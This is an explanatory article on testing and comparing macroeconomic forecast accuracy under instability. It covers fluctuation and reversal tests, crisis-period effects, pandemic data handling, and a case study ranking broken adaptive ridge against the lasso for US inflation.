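Suppose the second method's squared error is lower by 0.8 on average for 60 months, then higher by 0.8 for the next 60. The monthly differences vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The average difference over all 120 months is about zero, so the test detects no difference in accuracy. The reversal also raises σ̂ from 1 to about 1.28, because the formula treats the change in the average as noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that when the average difference varies over time, the test's false-alarm rate falls to zero in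 large samples instead of staying at 5%. The test can also lose power to detect real differences.

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes a similar problem with tests for bias. Inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll, were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. These errors offset each other so closely that a standard test found no evidence of bias, with p-values of about 0.8. Repeating the test in rolling windows clearly rejected the hypothesis of no bias for both sets of forecasts.

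Comparing methods over time requires tracking their forecast errors, not just testing the coefficients for breaks. In one of Rossi's examples, a forecaster ignores a predictor whose coefficient never changes. If that coefficient is 1, the noise variance is 1 and the predictor's variance rises from 1 to 4, the forecaster's MSFE rises from 2 to 5. If the coefficient instead doubles while the predictor's standard deviation halves, the same forecaster's MSFE doesn't change, despite the structural break.

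### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, calculate the average difference in a window of m forecasts and move the window through the test period:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m/2+1}^{t+m/2} d_j$$

The researcher plots F and checks whether it crosses a critical value. Because the test uses many windows, the critical value is higher than for a single average, at about 3.01 at the 5% level when each window covers 30% of the forecasts. In the example above, a 36-month window that lies entirely within one half gives a value of about 3.7 or −3.7, so the test detects both the early advantage and the reversal.

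Rossi applies the test to monthly changes in the pound-dollar exchange rate. One model predicts these changes from the difference between UK and US interest rates, and the benchmark predicts no change. Over the whole test period, their typical errors were almost identical, at 2.49% and 2.45%. (Rossi labels these figures MSFEs, but their size shows that they are square roots.) The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

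*What drives the European carbon market?* (2024) forecasts carbon prices with Bayesian VARs that include one or two factors. At the 12-month horizon, these models were significantly better than every benchmark in late 2020 and part of 2021, but their relative performance worsened at the end of 2022.

The researcher has to choose the window length. Short windows give too many false alarms, while long ones can average over a reversal in the methods' relative accuracy. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) avoids fixing the length by searching over unknown periods and forecast horizons together.

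Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test is more suitable if the researcher expects one lasting switch in relative accuracy. It combines a statistic for the average difference over the whole sample with a statistic for a change at an unknown date. If only the first statistic is significant, one method was better throughout. If only the second is significant, the relative accuracy changed, and the test also estimates the date of the change. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest instead applying standard break tests, including Andrews's, to the average of d.

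A model that forecast more accurately in the past may not continue to do so. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, Smetanina (2018) therefore separates evaluating past forecasts from selecting a model for the next one, and proposes a second ranking based on which model the researcher expects to do better next period.

### When three quarters outweigh twenty years

A crisis can make one method look much more accurate than another while making the evidence for that difference look weaker. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter growth in US nominal GDP with a naive forecast of no growth. The survey should be much more accurate, since nominal GDP nearly always grows.

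| Test period | Survey's typical error | Naive typical error | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 |
| 2000 to third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 |

Adding three quarters improved the survey's relative accuracy, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant, and the fluctuation test no longer rejected the null hypothesis. Those three quarters account for about 81% of the naive forecast's squared errors over the longer period.

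The reason is that an extreme difference raises the average and the estimated noise together. Suppose one difference equals D and the other P − 1 are negligible. The average is D/P and the standard deviation is about D/√P, so the test statistic is

$$\sqrt{P}\times\frac{D/P}{D/\sqrt{P}} = 1$$

however large D is. The ranking itself can also turn on a few periods. A method whose squared error is lower by 0.1 in 117 months but higher by 10 in three others has the higher MSFE over the ten years.

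Iacone and colleagues therefore recommend two other tests for short episodes. The S test is for an episode whose date is known, and it tests whether the difference in accuracy was unusual compared with the differences in ordinary periods. The MAX procedure checks whether the largest squared difference falls in a late monitoring period. If that period covers four of 80 forecasts, the largest squared difference falls there by chance 5% of the time.

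In their simulations, two forecasters each observe the same predictor with noise. The table shows how often each test found a difference when the variance of one forecaster's noise was four times the other's.

| Periods with the extra noise | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 100% | 99% | 5% | 6% |
| Last 20 | 55% | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| Last one | 5% | 3% | 43% | 34% |

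No single test works well in all three cases. Iacone and colleagues advise excluding short periods of extreme instability from the main comparison. Researchers who do this should still report those periods separately, because forecast errors matter most in crises.

### What to do with pandemic data

The months after March 2020 also cause a problem for later forecasts, because the models are estimated on data that include those months. The simplest solution is to drop them. Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, find that this may be acceptable for estimating the parameters but is inappropriate for forecasting, because it may understate uncertainty.

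*Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) lets users treat the 2020–21 values of real-activity series, such as industrial production, as missing and fill them in from financial series and prices. The data set's usual outlier rule, which removes values more than ten interquartile ranges from the median, does not apply to the pandemic. The shock hit most series at once, so removing the affected values as isolated outliers could discard useful information about the economy.

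Another approach keeps these months but gives their errors a larger variance. If a month's shocks are ten times their usual size, that month gets a hundredth of the normal weight in estimation. Lenza and Primiceri estimate how far volatility jumped at the start of the pandemic and how quickly it faded. If volatility reaches ten times its normal level and the excess shrinks by 20% a month, it is still 3.4 times normal six months later, so forecast ranges stay wide.

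Stochastic volatility models, in which the error variance drifts, also reduce the weight on extreme months. But *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) explains that these models usually treat changes in volatility as highly persistent, so a brief spike can widen forecast ranges for too long. Adding an outlier component allows volatility to jump for a single period. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) uses a prior that puts the average frequency of these outliers at one every four years, and finds signs of them even before the pandemic.

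Which version forecasts better depends on how long the turbulence lasts. A forecast range that returned to its normal width after one quarter would have missed the rebound in US output in the third quarter of 2020, but one that stayed wide for years would have been uninformative.

*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19* (Ng, 2021) treats the pandemic as a new kind of shock and uses COVID indicators to remove its effects before estimation. The estimated responses to ordinary economic shocks are then similar to those from before 2020, while responses to the COVID shock are much larger but shorter-lived.

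Extreme values still enter the forecast as predictors even when the coefficients are protected from them. If the coefficient on last quarter's growth is 0.3, a fall of 8% lowers the next forecast by 2.4 percentage points. In 2020, that reduction would have come just before the rebound.

### Different methods on the same data

Comparisons across families of methods have produced different results on the value of modelling instability. Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2017), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables Under Model Instability*, forecast US GDP growth and inflation with models whose parameters stayed constant, changed often by small amounts, or changed rarely by large amounts. Allowing for change improved density forecasts but not point forecasts. Combining models brought similar gains, but no combination beat the best single model, which had drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility.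 Part of the improvement may therefore come from modelling changes in volatility rather than in the coefficients.

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change*, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone reached a more favourable conclusion using the US data available at the time of each forecast. Their VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility had a lower MSFE for inflation than VARs with fixed coefficients, drifting models based on inflation alone, and a no-change forecast. It also forecast unemployment and the interest rate accurately. The two studies used different rival models and test designs, so their results do not give a general ranking. In Bauwens and colleagues' earlier comparison, models with breaks or drift gained most after mid-2007, which suggests the test period matters too.

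### Broken adaptive ridge and US inflation

A November 2026 study shows how much a ranking can depend on the period, the horizon and the estimation window. Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, forecast US consumer price inflation from 121 monthly series in FRED-MD, a public database, covering 1960 to 2025. Broken adaptive ridge (BAR) starts with ridge regression, then repeats it with a penalty that depends on the previous estimates:

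$$\lambda\sum_j\frac{\beta_j^2}{\tilde\beta_j^2}$$

Here β̃_j is predictor j's coefficient from the previous round. The penalty on small coefficients grows each round until they reach zero. Once the estimates settle, each remaining predictor adds about λ to the penalty, whatever the size of its coefficient, so BAR comes close to penalising the number of predictors. For uncorrelated predictors with a variance of 1 and λ = 0.01, BAR sets a least-squares coefficient of 0.19 to zero but reduces a coefficient of 1 only to 0.99. The lasso would reduce both by the same amount, unless the smaller one reached zero first.

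The table shows typical errors (the square root of the MSFE) divided by those of a one-lag autoregression. The rolling window held 360 months for forecasts up to 2000 and 492 afterwards.

| Period and window | BAR, 1 month | Lasso, 1 month | BAR, 6 months | Lasso, 6 months | BAR, 12 months | Lasso, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019, rolling | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
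| 1990–2019, expanding | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| 2020–21, rolling | 1.10 | 0.84 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 2020–21, expanding | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 2022–25, rolling | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2022–25, expanding | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Before the pandemic, BAR was the best method one month ahead under both windows, with errors about 14% smaller than the autoregression's. With the rolling window, much of this advantage built up between 2000 and 2010. Cubadda and colleagues also tracked the cumulative difference in squared errors. BAR's forecasts deteriorated sharply at the 12-month horizon in 2009 and at the six-month horizon during the pandemic. They report sizeable gains one month ahead in the same episodes. For the pandemic, however, this doesn't fit their rolling-window averages. BAR's one-month errors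 were 10% larger than the autoregression's, while the lasso's were 16% smaller, so any gains from BAR must have been confined to part of the period.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the accuracy measure. In 2020–21, a version of the lasso that penalises coefficients with small initial estimates more heavily had a one-month error 29% larger than the autoregression's on a measure based on squared errors, but its average absolute error was 7% smaller. It was usually more accurate but made a few very large errors, which squaring magnified.

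Changing the window had even larger effects. With an expanding window, BAR's six-month disadvantage in 2020–21 became an advantage. Its 12-month ratio for 1990–2019 rose from 1.02 to 1.37, although the corresponding ratio for average absolute errors was only 1.07. A single forecast error about 18 times the autoregression's typical error could produce a ratio of 1.37 over 360 months. The 12-month results are hard to reconcile with Cubadda and colleagues' statement that the two windows lead to identical conclusions before the pandemic.

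They suggest that a few strong signals drive inflation in the short run, while predictive power at longer horizons is spread across more predictors, which suits BAR less well. BAR shrinks large coefficients only lightly, so an extreme value of a selected predictor passes almost fully into the forecast. This may also contribute to its worst errors.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test uses the data available when each forecast would have been made, before later revisions. The BAR study instead used data published in June 2026 for its entire test. The training data for pretrained models may also include the outcomes they are tested on.

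Preparing the data can also leak later information into the comparison. Giacomini and Rossi compared how well a structural model of the European economy and two Bayesian VARs fitted the data over time. When they removed trends estimated on the full sample, the structural model fitted much better from the early 1990s. When they estimated the trends within each rolling window, that advantage disappeared, and the VAR with two lags fitted better for nearly the whole period.

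The researcher should fix the estimation windows, the rule for choosing penalties and the treatment of pandemic data before seeing the test results. *Have Standard VARs Remained Stable* reports that forecasts of US GDP growth and unemployment after the financial crisis were very sensitive to the estimation period. If one method gets a better window than another, the measured difference between the methods will include the effect of the window.

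Comparisons need simple benchmarks, and one may not be enough. In yearly data, Rossi found periods, especially in the 1950s, when economic variables predicted the extra return on US shares better than a random walk did, but none of them beat the historical average.

Results by sub-period should use dates set in advance and include the number of forecasts and the average absolute error alongside the MSFE. The BAR study reports both measures for three periods, but its pandemic results cover only 24 months.
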